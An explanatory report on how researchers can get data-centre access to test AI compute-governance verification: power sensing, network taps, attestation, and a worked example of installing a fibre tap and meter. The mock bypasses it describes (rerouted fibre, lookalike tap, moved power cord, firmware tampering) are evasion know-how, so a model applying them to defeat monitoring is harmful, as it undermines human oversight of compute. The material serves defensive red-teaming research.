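# Data-centre access programmes for hardware experiments on AI safety and compute governance

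## Why some AI governance research needs access to a data centre

Compute governance means overseeing AI through the chips and data centres it runs on. Companies train and run the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips at a time, which fill buildings and draw as much electricity as a town. Unlike a model, which fits on a disk, these buildings can't be carried across a border. So governments that want to regulate advanced AI, alone or through binding agreements with each other, may find it easier to start by checking what the hardware is being used for.

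Data-centre access programmes let researchers test methods for AI safety and compute governance on real equipment. Some programmes give researchers remote use of a whole machine. Others let them visit and open a server, attach a sensor to a wire or fit a new device to a cable. Most computer science research doesn't need this access and can be done through a rented cloud account.

### Provers, verifiers and claims

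The prover operates the computers and makes a claim about their use, and the verifier checks that claim. Two rival states might each take both roles. Companies also have an interest in verification. Fortune (2026), reporting on the Pacing the Frontier statement of July 2026, explained that no laboratory can credibly slow down alone and that the laboratories want a way to verify that all of them are slowing together.

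In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya says a check should be good enough to make the expected return from cheating negative. If a prover gains G by cheating unnoticed and loses L if the verifier catches it, the chance of being caught, p, must be greater than G / (G + L). For a prover that values a secret lead at nine times what it would lose by exposure, p must be above 0.9. Diplomats can argue about G and L, but p depends on the equipment and on the skill of the people attacking it, so it can't be worked out from a design document.

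A verification claim is a specific statement to check, such as "this cluster ran only inference this month". Inference is running a finished model to get answers, whereas training produces the model. Three kinds of claim come up repeatedly, and Lucid Computing proposes to attack those three first in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. Lucid is a start-up with a test facility in Sunnyvale, California, and another in a European research institute.

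One claim that may need verifying is where the chips are. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that checks on how buyers use exported chips could serve the same security aims as country-wide bans while costing sellers less. Someone trying to fake a chip's location might move a server, or transplant the part that identifies it into another machine.

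Another claim to check is that the chips only run models and do not train them. The obvious way to cheat is to train models in the gaps between inference jobs. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, points out that inference-only checks could support a coordinated pause on training, whereas checking that training stays within an agreed limit is technically harder but would let some training continue.

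The last is about which model is loaded. An auditor who has tested one version of a model learns little if the operator then serves a different one, and users cannot currently tell from the answers alone which version they are using.

All three claims are awkward to verify because checking declared work does not rule out undeclared work. Baker and colleagues split verification into two tasks, checking that declared work was what the prover said it was and checking that there was no undeclared work. For example, a flawless proof that a permitted model wrote every answer on a list gives the verifier no information about what the chips did between those answers. To find that out, somebody has to account for all of the machines' activity, which usually means measuring the machines.

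### The parts of a cluster

The GPU (graphics processing unit) is the chip that does the arithmetic for training and inference. GPUs sit in a server, a computer in a flat metal case that also holds ordinary processors, memory and storage. Each server in Lucid's European project has eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Servers are mounted in a rack, a tall frame with power strips and network switches. A cluster is a set of servers wired to work together, in one rack or across thousands.

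Every server of this kind also contains a second, much smaller computer, the management controller, which keeps running when the rest of the server is off. Operators use it to restart machines remotely, read temperatures and power draw, and install firmware, the low-level software that starts before everything else. This makes it an attractive target, because someone who controls it can make changes below the operating system that checks running on the operating system may not detect.

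A network card connects the server to the other machines. Links inside the cluster carry data between GPUs at very high rates, because chips that share a training run must keep exchanging intermediate results. Links out of the cluster lead to storage, the operator's other sites and the internet, and normally carry far less. A question and its answer may take up a few kilobytes, while the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that training produces) can take up several terabytes. A verifier worried about stolen or smuggled models will therefore care most about the outward links, while one who wants to tell training from inference will want to see the traffic inside the cluster.

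The power feed runs from the building's supply through the rack's power strips to each server and then to each GPU. What a meter measures depends on where it sits along this path. A meter on the rack measures the total power drawn by everything in it, including fans, while one on a GPU's own supply wires tracks that chip alone from moment to moment.

### Four levels of access

Access to this equipment comes in degrees, each of which asks the host to accept more risk than the one before.

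The least demanding form of access is a cloud account. The customer rents part of a machine, and the provider's software stays between the customer and the hardware. A fair amount of verification research fits within these limits. For example, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system with which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each answer came from it. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that anyone can check without repeating the computation or seeing its secret inputs. Since this is mathematics and software, rented GPUs should be enough for much of the development. But a cloud customer cannot test whether a server still passes attestation with doctored firmware on its management controller, because no sensible provider would allow that on a machine it rents to others. In attestation,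 a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software loaded on it.

Bare-metal access gives the researcher remote control of a whole physical machine with no provider software in between. This suits experiments on recomputation, in which the verifier reruns a sample of the declared work and compares the result with the recorded output. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on AI verification, lists two problems that make this comparison difficult. GPUs can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order, and some models route their inputs among internal sub-networks in ways that are hard to reproduce. A researcher who controls the drivers and all the software above them can track down such differences. But because the access is remote, the researcher can read the GPU's built-in power sensor but cannot attach a second instrument to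 check its accuracy.

Some experiments require permission to attach instruments on site. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a wire and measures its current without cutting it. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current and fitted a statistical model to the permitted work only. The model then flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches in which the GPU was training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five different ways. However, if the operator runs training while the verifier is recording the permitted work, the monitor can later miss hidden training. Someone therefore has to supervise the recording as well as the coil, which is another reason to be on site. An instrument that only takes measurements cannot test whether a device that blocks forbidden traffic would also break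 legitimate jobs.

Some of this research requires the host to accept in-path devices on live work, meaning equipment that real traffic or control signals must pass through. Lucid's European design includes a programmable network card and a traffic shaper, which limit what may enter and leave the servers while the institute's own jobs are running. If such a device fails, the jobs stop, so few operators volunteer. Network taps, which copy or fingerprint the traffic on a cable, may or may not be in-path. A passive optical tap diverts some of the light in a fibre and lets the rest continue, while an active tap receives and resends each packet, so a fault in it can disrupt the network.

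Even this level of access has a large limit, because access to one building cannot test a prover's claim that it has no other building. Lucid concedes that its system cannot verify what happens on chips that nobody has declared or fitted with devices.

### Six ways to verify, and which need physical trials

Verification can rely on more than hardware. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, drew on existing literature and 18 expert interviews to set out six approaches, which they call layers. They focus on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months, under an agreement between states that may be determined to cheat. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully built, and that several together would still work if one failed. They do not sort the layers by whether they need physical trials, so the last column of the table is an inference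 from the research problems they list.

| Approach | How it would work | Main weakness, according to Baker and colleagues | Physical trials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip runs only approved software and keeps traces of its activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing | Yes, including attacks on opened hardware |
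| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip | Yes |
| Analog sensors | Secured computers rerun part of the declared work, and power meters or similar sensors show whether the total adds up | Needs separate trusted clusters, and sensors that someone must make and install | Yes |
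| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are | No |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices lie | No |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence from people, networks and signals | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to confirm | No |

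The three approaches that rely on people are closest to ready, and they have precedents. The other three could be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined prover could evade them until research has advanced substantially. They call for pilot programmes and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Not all of that research needs a data centre. Detecting code that a prover has written to fool a partial rerun is a software problem, and predicting how much power a job should draw is mostly one too. Other items on the list require physical work: building taps and sensors, designing server enclosures that reveal tampering, and checking that a finished chip matches its published design.

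A good result on a laboratory bench may not show that the sensor approach would work in a data centre. The verifier estimates the total computation from power readings, subtracts the declared work it has confirmed, and treats the remainder as suspect, so an error in the estimate could hide undeclared work. Lucid's target is an error of at most 10% when it infers computation from the power draw of H100s. On the sixteen GPUs in its project, that is less than two chips' worth of work. If the error ran in the same direction across a hundred thousand chips, it could hide the work of ten thousand, which is well within the scale that Baker and colleagues think an agreement should catch. The errors might instead partly cancel out, but finding out would require measurements on many machines doing ordinary work.

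Cankaya observes that rerunning a job on identical hardware can identify the conditions that produced an output, but that using the prover's own technology to detect the prover's lies looks fallible. Baker and colleagues propose small trusted clusters that both sides can physically secure. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead tries to remove the need for mutually trusted chips by controlling how information moves between the prover's servers and the auditing environment. Both approaches depend heavily on walls, locks and cables, and simulation is a poor way to test these.

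### The distance between an algorithm and an installed system

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that is building its own pilot, has a status report called the Verification SitRep, which grades progress on the components a verifier would need to classify work by recomputation. According to Lucid, the algorithms have made significant progress, but almost everything needed to turn them into a working installation has not. The report rates four items "not on track": the security of the servers that do the recomputing, the reporting of results, assurance that taps are correctly installed, and physical security and audits. Red teaming of recomputation has not started.

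Tap installation illustrates why these items are slow. An algorithm that compares traffic with declared work takes a complete record of the traffic as input. In a real cluster, the record is complete only if every relevant cable has a tap, no spare cable bypasses one, and nobody has swapped a tap since the last inspection. A single missed link could carry the work that the prover wants to hide. Lucid identifies the number of in-path devices and the need to verify their installation as the hardest parts of scaling from two servers to a hundred thousand chips.

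The grades warrant some caution, because Lucid cites them to justify its own testbed and they cover only recomputation, which is one part of what Baker and colleagues describe. Amodo is more optimistic. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, it expects verification tools to become more robust and precise step by step, and wants intelligence, whistleblowers and audits alongside them. Still, nobody seems to dispute that the tools are not yet ready to deploy. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, argues in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training would therefore probably mean, today, switching data centres off and sending in inspectors, and that working tools would allow the data centres to be switched back on. This argument does not depend on any particular grade.

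Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* says that shortages of talent, funding and capacity to coordinate are holding the field back. Borrowed servers would not fix any of these by themselves, but Cankaya wants to recruit people such as data-centre network engineers, specialists in analog circuits and designers of programmable chips, who need hardware to work on. The lack of hardware and the lack of engineers probably reinforce each other, since a project will struggle to hire hardware engineers without hardware, or to justify the hardware without engineers. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes that government supply both, through a fully verifiable data centre and research programmes at two US funding agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation.

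The AViD workshop on 17 May 2026 focused on how these methods fare outside the laboratory. The AI safety organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted it alongside a large academic security conference, and more than a hundred researchers and engineers attended. The workshop summary lists hostile surroundings, limited trust, operational complexity and strict confidentiality as constraints, and these conflict with one another.

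Attestation is one example. Confidential computing, which keeps code and data in a protected area of the processor, can already provide evidence that the expected model is loaded and that nobody has altered the code. But the verifier has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, including how they manage the encryption keys. Confidential computing also gives limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access, so the servers may need enclosures that prevent or record tampering. Current versions are typically impractical for the most powerful models because the weights are too big. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that in a data centre controlled by a hostile state, evidence that comes mainly from inside the machines is unlikely to be enough, and that measurements from outside the machines would better resist some kinds of manipulation.

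Outside measurements pose a separate problem, because the host will want to know what else they reveal. Power readings are noisy and coarse, which limits the detail available to the verifier but also helps protect the prover's trade secrets. Participants suggested open designs for sensors, so that both sides could check that a device passes on only what they have agreed.

Some participants would prefer not to add equipment to existing data centres, because of the cost, the delay and the new security holes it can open. Under a proposal from Mauricio Baker of RAND, the verifier would challenge the prover's machines to show what is in their memory, or demand cryptographic proof that they have erased it, and use the results to infer what work is being done. If this succeeded, hosts would need to accept far fewer devices. The method would presumably still need trials on real servers, because a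 prover might keep data in a component that the challenge does not reach, and finding such a component requires examining an actual machine.

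## Public testbeds and donated computing time

Several organisations already lend computers to researchers free of charge. Most grant computing time, which lets researchers run programs on the organisation's machines. Even a large grant of computing time may not include hardware access, which is permission to change or measure the machine itself, for example by replacing its firmware or clipping a sensor to its power cable.

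### Computing time for AI research

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs a free computing cluster for machine learning safety researchers. By the end of 2024 it had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers, according to CAIS's *AISN #45* (2024). The cluster still appears to be running, since its documentation was online in July 2026, but it may have shrunk. In 2025 CAIS said it had 256 A100s, the NVIDIA data-centre GPU that preceded the H100, whereas CAIS's *CAIS Compute Cluster* lists 80 in ten servers. In 2025 CAIS was accepting new outside applicants only if they held an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. It is unclear whether that restriction still holds.

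The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies* sets no limit on GPU-hours for full projects. These run for one or two four-month periods, after which researchers can apply for more time, and single jobs longer than 48 hours need staff approval. CAIS excludes work that makes models more capable in general. It says it is most excited about transparency and robustness to attack, so researchers who want to study compute verification would probably have to argue that their work qualifies.

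The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) rents bare-metal servers from Oracle but doesn't give its users bare-metal access. They log in remotely and request GPUs through Slurm, a program that queues jobs and assigns machines to them. CAIS's *Getting Started* demonstrates this with a command that displays the GPU's power draw, as measured by the GPU itself. A researcher could therefore study whether those readings reveal hidden training. Checking them against a separate meter would require someone to enter Oracle's building, which CAIS presumably can't authorise.

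The US government's much larger programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), offers time on public supercomputers and on services that companies contribute. It began in January 2024 as a pilot that was due to expire two years later (Government Executive, 2026). In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced an operations centre that will turn the pilot into a lasting programme. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026), the centre will receive $35 million over five years, and the pilot had by then served about 900 research teams and educators.

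*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the terms, which the new centre may revise. Everyone on a project must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, though most of the resources don't require US citizenship. Applicants can send a proposal of under three pages at any time. They hear back within three months and then have up to twelve months to use what they receive. For up to three months on one system, they can send a shorter application, which reviewers decide on within two weeks. Researchers must make their results openly available. The security and trustworthiness of AI is one of the programme's focus areas, so a verification project should fit more easily here than at CAIS.

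Every provider, including AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, has representatives on the committee that matches projects to machines. This could be awkward for researchers studying how to catch AI companies misreporting their chip use. Applicants who request only government-funded machines can have their proposals hidden from the private partners.

NAIRR asks applicants to state their needs in GPU-hours, terabytes, tokens or dollars, but none of these units can describe a request to open a server. Computing time is easy to donate in small amounts because the host can delete the files when a job ends and assign the GPU to someone else. An experiment on the hardware may alter a server in ways that deleting files doesn't undo, so the host would have to inspect the server before anyone else could rely on it, and might have to retire it. A staff member also has to be present during the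 experiment. Even with the whole CAIS cluster for a year, a researcher would be unable to test a management controller that had been tampered with.

### Testbeds that lend whole machines

NAIRR can also assign projects to testbeds, which are facilities for experiments on computer systems, so what an award permits depends on where the committee assigns the project. Three American testbeds show how much access such facilities can give. CloudLab has well over a thousand servers, most of them at the University of Utah, the University of Wisconsin and Clemson University. The Experimental Computing Laboratory (ExCL), at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is smaller and has more varied hardware. The AI Testbed at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is part of the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) and has AI chips from companies other than NVIDIA.

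| Testbed | How to apply | How long access lasts | Installing one's own equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudLab | A senior researcher registers a project, and staff review it within a few days | A few hours per experiment, longer on request | Some servers have free card slots, with no stated rule on whether users may fill them |
| ExCL | A proposal each quarter, or a request for a smaller, short-term allocation at any time | Usually three or six months | No stated procedure |
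| Argonne AI Testbed | A proposal to the director's discretionary programme, then an account | Not stated; up to twelve months through NAIRR | No stated procedure |

### CloudLab

CloudLab is free to register for and gives users "root" access, which is full control of a server's operating system. Users may do whatever they like inside their own experiment, including replacing the operating system. According to the CloudLab manual, project leaders must be faculty, senior research staff or people of similar rank, because the leader decides who else may join and answers for what they do. A student who wants to run a verification experiment therefore has to find a supervisor first.

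CloudLab separates its users mainly by giving them different machines, whereas a commercial cloud relies on software. It assigns each server and its local disks to one experiment at a time, and some experiments can also have exclusive use of a network switch. Logins and experimental traffic travel over separate networks. CloudLab loads a disk image onto a machine when an experiment starts and cleans up when it ends. This separation protects users from each other and makes measurements more reliable, since nobody else's job is running on the same chips.

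Recomputation is probably the verification method that benefits most. CloudLab users can publish a profile, which describes an experiment's machines, network and software and lets other users start the same set-up. One team could act as the prover and publish its profile and outputs. Another could act as the verifier and try to reproduce the outputs, first on the same type of GPU and then on a different one. CloudLab's *Hardware* lists four servers with four A100s each and two machines with a single H100 each, as well as older GPUs. These are enough to study why results differ between chips, but not to study a cluster.

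Researchers could also do some work on network devices. Fifteen servers at Clemson each have two GPUs and a programmable network card, the kind of component that Lucid plans to put in the path of live traffic in Europe. A researcher could write and debug traffic-limiting software on these cards, where a mistake would interrupt only their own experiment. Utah has eight switches on which users can install an operating system of their choice. Someone who controls a switch can usually set it to copy the traffic from a chosen link, which makes it a software version of a network tap. But the 200 servers wired to those switches have no GPUs, so the traffic wouldn't come from a real AI job of any size.

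CloudLab also has sixteen servers, all at Utah, with spare slots and power supplies large enough for data-centre GPUs or other cards. Staff grant access case by case and ask for a reason. A researcher with a prototype security card might persuade staff to install it as a favour, but a CloudLab account doesn't include this service.

### Oak Ridge's Experimental Computing Laboratory

To use ExCL, researchers must show that they need its equipment for experimental computer science. They must also be competent with the machine they want at the level of privilege they request, so someone who wants deeper control has to show more skill. This seems a sensible rule for any host that lets outsiders change firmware. Finally, ExCL must have enough hardware and staff to meet the request, so it may reject a good proposal because nobody has time to support it.

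ExCL's equipment suits hardware research better than CloudLab's in some respects. Its *System Overview* lists two H100s, six A100s, four AMD MI300A chips (which combine a processor and a GPU) and several FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure. Engineers could use an FPGA to prototype the logic of a tap or a secure sensor. ExCL also owns a high-performance oscilloscope, which records rapid changes in voltage.

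ExCL offers privileged bare-metal access on machines it assigns to one user at a time. But jobs on the servers with its H100s, its MI300As and four of its A100s must go through Slurm, as they do at CAIS. Anyone who wants full control of an H100 server would probably have to negotiate for it.

ExCL's rules would also stop most red teaming. The user agreement forbids malicious software, getting around access controls, reverse engineering copyrighted firmware, and obtaining information "by causing some system component to function incorrectly". The last of these closely describes a fault attack, in which someone disturbs a chip's voltage or timing to extract a secret. The rules are reasonable for a shared government computer, but they prohibit much of what an attacker would try against a server that is supposed to prove which model it is running. A red team would need written permission for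 each prohibited activity, and the agreement provides no way to get it.

Some of ExCL's machines require a non-disclosure agreement with the manufacturer, which might restrict what a researcher could publish about a flaw. Users have no expectation of privacy, and the laboratory may inspect their files and disclose what it finds without asking them. Foreign nationals wait 15 to 35 days for approval and then get "cyber-only" access, so a foreign engineer could not bring in a new sensor under this procedure.

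### Argonne's AI Testbed

Argonne runs its testbed to find out how new AI chips can help science. Researchers can apply to use machines from Cerebras, Graphcore and Groq, and can use SambaNova's through a service that runs models for them. ALCF's introduction to the testbed doesn't state how much control users get. It describes a typical procedure for getting computing time, in which users get a project approved, open an account, transfer their data and add team members.

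Researchers could still use Argonne's testbed to check whether recomputation gives matching results on chips with very different designs, which they can't do on the other testbeds. Most verification work so far is on NVIDIA GPUs, and a prover might do its undeclared work on other hardware. ExCL has a few Groq cards as well, but no Cerebras or Graphcore machine.

Argonne is one of seven national laboratories with AI testbeds, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*. The department opens some testbeds to outside researchers and reserves others for joint projects with agencies, universities and companies. It has systems for classified data, and its staff already use the testbeds for red teaming. The red teaming described involves trying to draw out dangerous behaviour from AI models, so a team that wanted to attack the servers would be asking for something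 new. Still, the department seems a more promising host than a university because it is used to secrecy and hostile testing.

### Where could a researcher measure a server's power from outside?

A researcher might want to record the power a server draws while it trains a model, using a meter that the server's software can't influence. This is a modest request by the standards of verification research, since it involves no attack and puts nothing in the path of live traffic. *Single-Node Power Demand During AI Training* reports that a server with eight H100s drew up to about 8.4 kilowatts under this sort of load.

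CAIS and Argonne offer no obvious way to take oscilloscope measurements on a server. ExCL has an oscilloscope, but a staff member would have to connect it, with suitable probes, to a server that other people are waiting to use.

CloudLab can be ruled out with more confidence because its staff have addressed the question directly. In *Query regarding programmatic energy measurements and Intel RAPL availability*, Dakhama (2026) asked how to collect external power readings during an experiment. Aleksander Maricq of CloudLab replied that no site was collecting them and that the last project to do so had been inactive for more than six years. The servers' management controllers measure power, but CloudLab doesn't let users fetch the readings. Maricq offered to have staff poll the controllers on a researcher's behalf, but warned that the readings might be minutes apart. Such readings would give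 a rough idea of a long training run's energy use, but would miss training that a prover had hidden in short gaps between other jobs.

Chameleon is another American testbed that lends whole machines, and it is available through NAIRR. Its *Power Monitoring* explains how to read a whole server's power draw with a single command on most of its Intel, AMD and GPU machines. The figure comes from the management controller and reaches the researcher through the server's operating system. A prover who controlled both could falsify it, so it is not the outside measurement a verifier needs.

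The experiment looks feasible in France. Grid'5000, a French network of research clusters, has fitted dedicated power meters to some of its machines in Lyon, Grenoble and Nancy. According to Grid'5000's *Energy consumption monitoring tutorial*, the meters take 50 measurements a second, but users get one average per second unless they add an option when they submit the job. Alumet's *Kwollect-input Plugin*, the manual for a tool that collects these readings, also lists metered clusters in Lille and Rennes. A researcher would need an account and a metered cluster with suitable GPUs.

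Grid'5000 also supplies readings from the management controllers, some of the rack power strips and the network equipment, according to its *Monitoring Using Kwollect*. A researcher could use these to measure how far meters at different points on the same power path disagree, which would help to show how much undeclared work could go undetected within the measurement error. An account doesn't obviously allow a researcher to move the meters or add one. The meters at Grid'5000 record whole servers, whereas Kimpson's coil measured the supply to a single GPU.

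Researchers who need finer measurements may have to build their own meters, as the team behind Dalek, another French cluster, did. The team wanted more flexibility than commercial meters offer, so it designed meters that sit between each machine's power supply and its components. Dalek's *Energy Measurement Platform* notes that meters in this position miss the 6–8% of power that the supply itself is expected to lose. The project also shows that instruments can be installed inside a research cluster's wiring when the cluster's own operators want them there.

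British researchers have their own GPU clusters. One of them, AccelerateAI at Swansea University, has 48 A100s and is closer to the CAIS model than to Grid'5000. According to SHAREing's *AccelerateAI*, it runs jobs through Slurm and is open only to Supercomputing Wales partner institutions and their collaborators.

None of these facilities mentions a study of AI verification in its description of its work. However, CloudLab lists security among its users' fields, and those users have published hundreds of papers, some of which may include relevant work on hardware security.

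## A cage in Sunnyvale for outside researchers

None of the three American testbeds compared above has a published procedure for researchers who want to install their own equipment. Lucid Computing, the start-up behind the European project, lets qualified researchers do so through its *Lab Access Program*, which gives them free use of a cage in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, on condition that they publish what they learn. This is a form of colocation, which means renting space, power and network links in someone else's data centre for one's own equipment. A cage is a fenced-off part of the floor reserved for one tenant. Lucid is presumably that tenant, so what it can let visitors do will depend partly on the building's rules.

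### What the cage contains

The cage has an overhead tray for fibre-optic cables and one cabinet, an enclosed rack with free space for instruments and other equipment. A cross-connect, a direct cable between two sets of equipment in the same facility, links the cage to Lucid's research infrastructure. Lucid has room to add more cabinets. It is considering GPUs for the site but doesn't guarantee any.

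Lucid Computing warns that the cage is not a full training cluster and is the wrong place to measure workload signatures across a cluster. These signatures are patterns in power use or traffic that distinguish one kind of work from another. The cage has no NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and no InfiniBand, a type of network that joins the servers in many training clusters. During training, exchanging results over such links can cause regular bursts of traffic and dips in power. A verifier might use these patterns to recognise training, but the cage would not produce them.

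Lucid recommends the site for trying out instruments, monitoring prototypes and procedures for physical audits. Visitors can also learn about cable paths, access controls and maintenance windows, which are periods set aside for work that might interrupt service. These details can decide whether a design is practical. For example, a verification scheme might need a tap on every cable that leaves a cluster, but if those cables share a crowded tray with other tenants' cables, an inspector may be unable to follow one from end to end. Someone who has only used a cloud account might never think of this problem.

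### Who may apply, and on what terms

Lucid invites applications from people who work on compute governance, AI safety verification or hardware security. It also welcomes policy researchers who want to see a data centre's constraints for themselves, as well as graduate students and independent researchers with a concrete test or learning goal. CloudLab requires a senior researcher to lead each project, and NAIRR requires the backing of an eligible American organisation. Lucid lists neither requirement, so its cage appears to be the easiest of the three for an independent researcher to use. However, Lucid doesn't define "qualified" or explain how it chooses between applicants.

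Applicants state how long they expect to need, and Lucid decides the length of each stay case by case. They must agree to publish a paper, a report, a blog post or an equivalent technical write-up, so a careful blog post about a failed prototype could meet the condition. Lucid sets no public deadline for publication and doesn't state whether it may read drafts first. Applicants should settle the question of drafts in advance because Lucid sells verification products itself. They should also ask who pays for instruments and insurance.

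### A worked example: one power meter and one fibre tap

There is no known account of a completed project in the cage, so the project below is hypothetical. It uses only what Lucid lists and equipment a researcher could bring.

The reason to install a tap comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which proposes putting taps on all the wires that carry information between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would compute hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later pick a hash and demand that the original data go to a secure facility for checking. The party being audited could not substitute more innocent data, because the hash would not match. A single cable without a tap could defeat the scheme, since data sent over it would leave no hash to check.

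The project would therefore test how hard it is to install a tap and a power meter correctly, and whether an inspector would notice if someone later bypassed them. The researcher would bring the tap, the meter, an ordinary server to act as the prover's machine, and a second computer to record what the tap copies. The server would exchange data with Lucid's equipment over the cross-connect. In the application, the researcher might ask for six weeks, with one maintenance window for the installation and several shorter visits for inspections. Lucid would need to approve each cabling change, and the data centre's technicians might have to make any changes in the overhead tray.

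**Choosing the tap.** The splitter in a passive fibre tap weakens the light that reaches the far end of the link. Engineers measure this loss in decibels, and a loss of 3 decibels halves the light. Suppose the link tolerates a total loss of 6 decibels and its cables and connectors already use up 2. An even splitter adds 3 on each side, for a total of 5, so both receivers should work with 1 decibel to spare. With a splitter that sends 70% of the light onwards, the live link loses only about 3.5 decibels in all, but the recording computer gets just 30% of the light. If the computer's other losses are the same, its total is about 7.2 decibels, which is over the limit, so it would miss data or receive nothing. The researcher would choose the even splitter, and would buy two because such links commonly use one fibre for each direction.

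**Choosing the meter.** A clamp-on meter senses the magnetic field around a wire. It reads almost nothing when clamped around a whole power cord, because the fields from the outgoing and returning currents cancel out. The researcher needs either an adapter that separates the wires or a meter that plugs in between the server and the cabinet's power strip. Many servers have two power supplies that share the load, and these need a meter on each cord because a single meter could miss about half the power.

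The researcher installs the splitters and power meters during a maintenance window. Before starting, they record the light level at both ends of the link, the number of transmission errors and the power draw shown on the power strip, if it has a display. Someone photographs the cable's route, if the building allows cameras. The researcher then stops the traffic, unplugs the fibre, cleans the connectors, fits the splitters and checks the light levels again. If the link doesn't recover within an agreed time, the researcher removes the splitters. The meters are easier to fit. If either power supply can run the server alone, the researcher can move one cord at a time without switching the machine off. Finally, the researcher puts numbered seals on the splitters and meters and photographs them.

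To check the copy, the researcher has the server send files with known contents, first at low speed and then at full speed, and compares hashes of what the recording computer receives with the server's records. The check is needed because a passive tap can't request retransmission. If the far end of the live link loses a packet, the server can usually resend it, but if only the recording computer loses it, neither end detects the loss. The researcher should also measure how much data a prover would have to keep in case an auditor asked for it. A link running at a full 10 gigabits per second carries 4.5 terabytes an hour in each direction.

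A colleague now plays a dishonest operator. On some days the colleague adds a second fibre around the tap, replaces the tap with a lookalike or moves a power cord to an outlet without a meter, and on other days changes nothing. An inspector visits with the photographs and looks for changes, without knowing whether there are any.

If the inspector catches ten bypasses out of ten, the researcher can be 95% confident only that the true detection rate is above about 74%. Deterring a prover with nine times as much to gain as to lose requires a rate above 90%. To show that with the same confidence, the inspector would have to catch 29 in a row, since 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. Even 29 successes would somewhat overstate the detection rate to expect elsewhere, because the inspector gets to know a single cabinet and would find an unfamiliar building harder.

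The write-up would list the parts and report the time each step took, the length of the interruption, the light lost, the share of data the tap missed, and every bypass the inspector overlooked. These figures would help with assurance of tap installation, one of the items Amodo grades "not on track". Lucid Computing plans to publish installation documents for the in-path devices in its European project, and a trial in Sunnyvale could test whether someone outside the project can follow such instructions.

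### What the project couldn't establish about training

The project would provide almost no evidence on whether a verifier can tell training from inference. An ordinary server sending test files doesn't behave like a GPU cluster, so even an accurate power meter would be measuring the wrong kind of load. The tap would be on an outward link, but the traffic most characteristic of large-scale training stays inside the cluster. Much of that traffic never enters an optical fibre, because NVLink usually carries it over copper within a server or rack.

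The researcher could bring a GPU server, but this would help only a little. Lucid doesn't state how much power the cabinet can supply, and a server with eight H100s can draw more than 8 kilowatts, more than some cabinets are built to deliver. Even with enough power, the researcher could study training on only one machine, not how hundreds synchronise. The project also couldn't show that a network tap can keep up with the fastest links in a modern AI data centre, which carry many times more data than the link in this example.

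A simpler project might suit the cage just as well. A policy researcher could write an inspection checklist, try it on the cabinet and report which questions an inspector couldn't answer by looking. This would need no GPUs, hardly any equipment and perhaps two days on site.

### What Lucid sells

According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), Lucid incorporated in Delaware in December 2024 and has about fifteen staff. In November 2026 it raised $13 million in a seed round, an early sale of shares to investors. The investors include Juniper Ventures, Lionheart Ventures, Halcyon Futures, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund and Acheter-Louer.fr, a French property-media group that invested $249,992. The price the French group paid implies that the whole company is worth about $104 million.

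Lucid sells engineering services and rents out dedicated computers that can produce evidence of what they ran. This evidence is an "AI Passport", a signed receipt that identifies the model, gives the results of policy checks and includes an attestation from the machine. The passport relies on confidential computing, which uses protected areas called trusted execution environments. According to Lucid's product documentation, its developer platform is open by invitation only. A customer can start a model with one command and attach "auditors", programs that check for problems such as toxic output or attempts to hijack the model through its inputs.

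Lucid also sells proof of location, which works by timing a chip's replies. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to a chip, and the chip signs a reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometres, because the signal has to travel both ways. Delays on the network can make a chip seem further away but never closer, though someone who stole the chip's signing key could answer from elsewhere. A landmark needs a known position and a good network connection but no GPU, so the Sunnyvale cage might be a reasonable place to test one.

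Demand for this product could depend on Congress. A House committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The bill would have the Commerce Department require location verification for exported advanced AI chips. Timing is one method that could qualify, though the bill doesn't prescribe it.

### The fellowships

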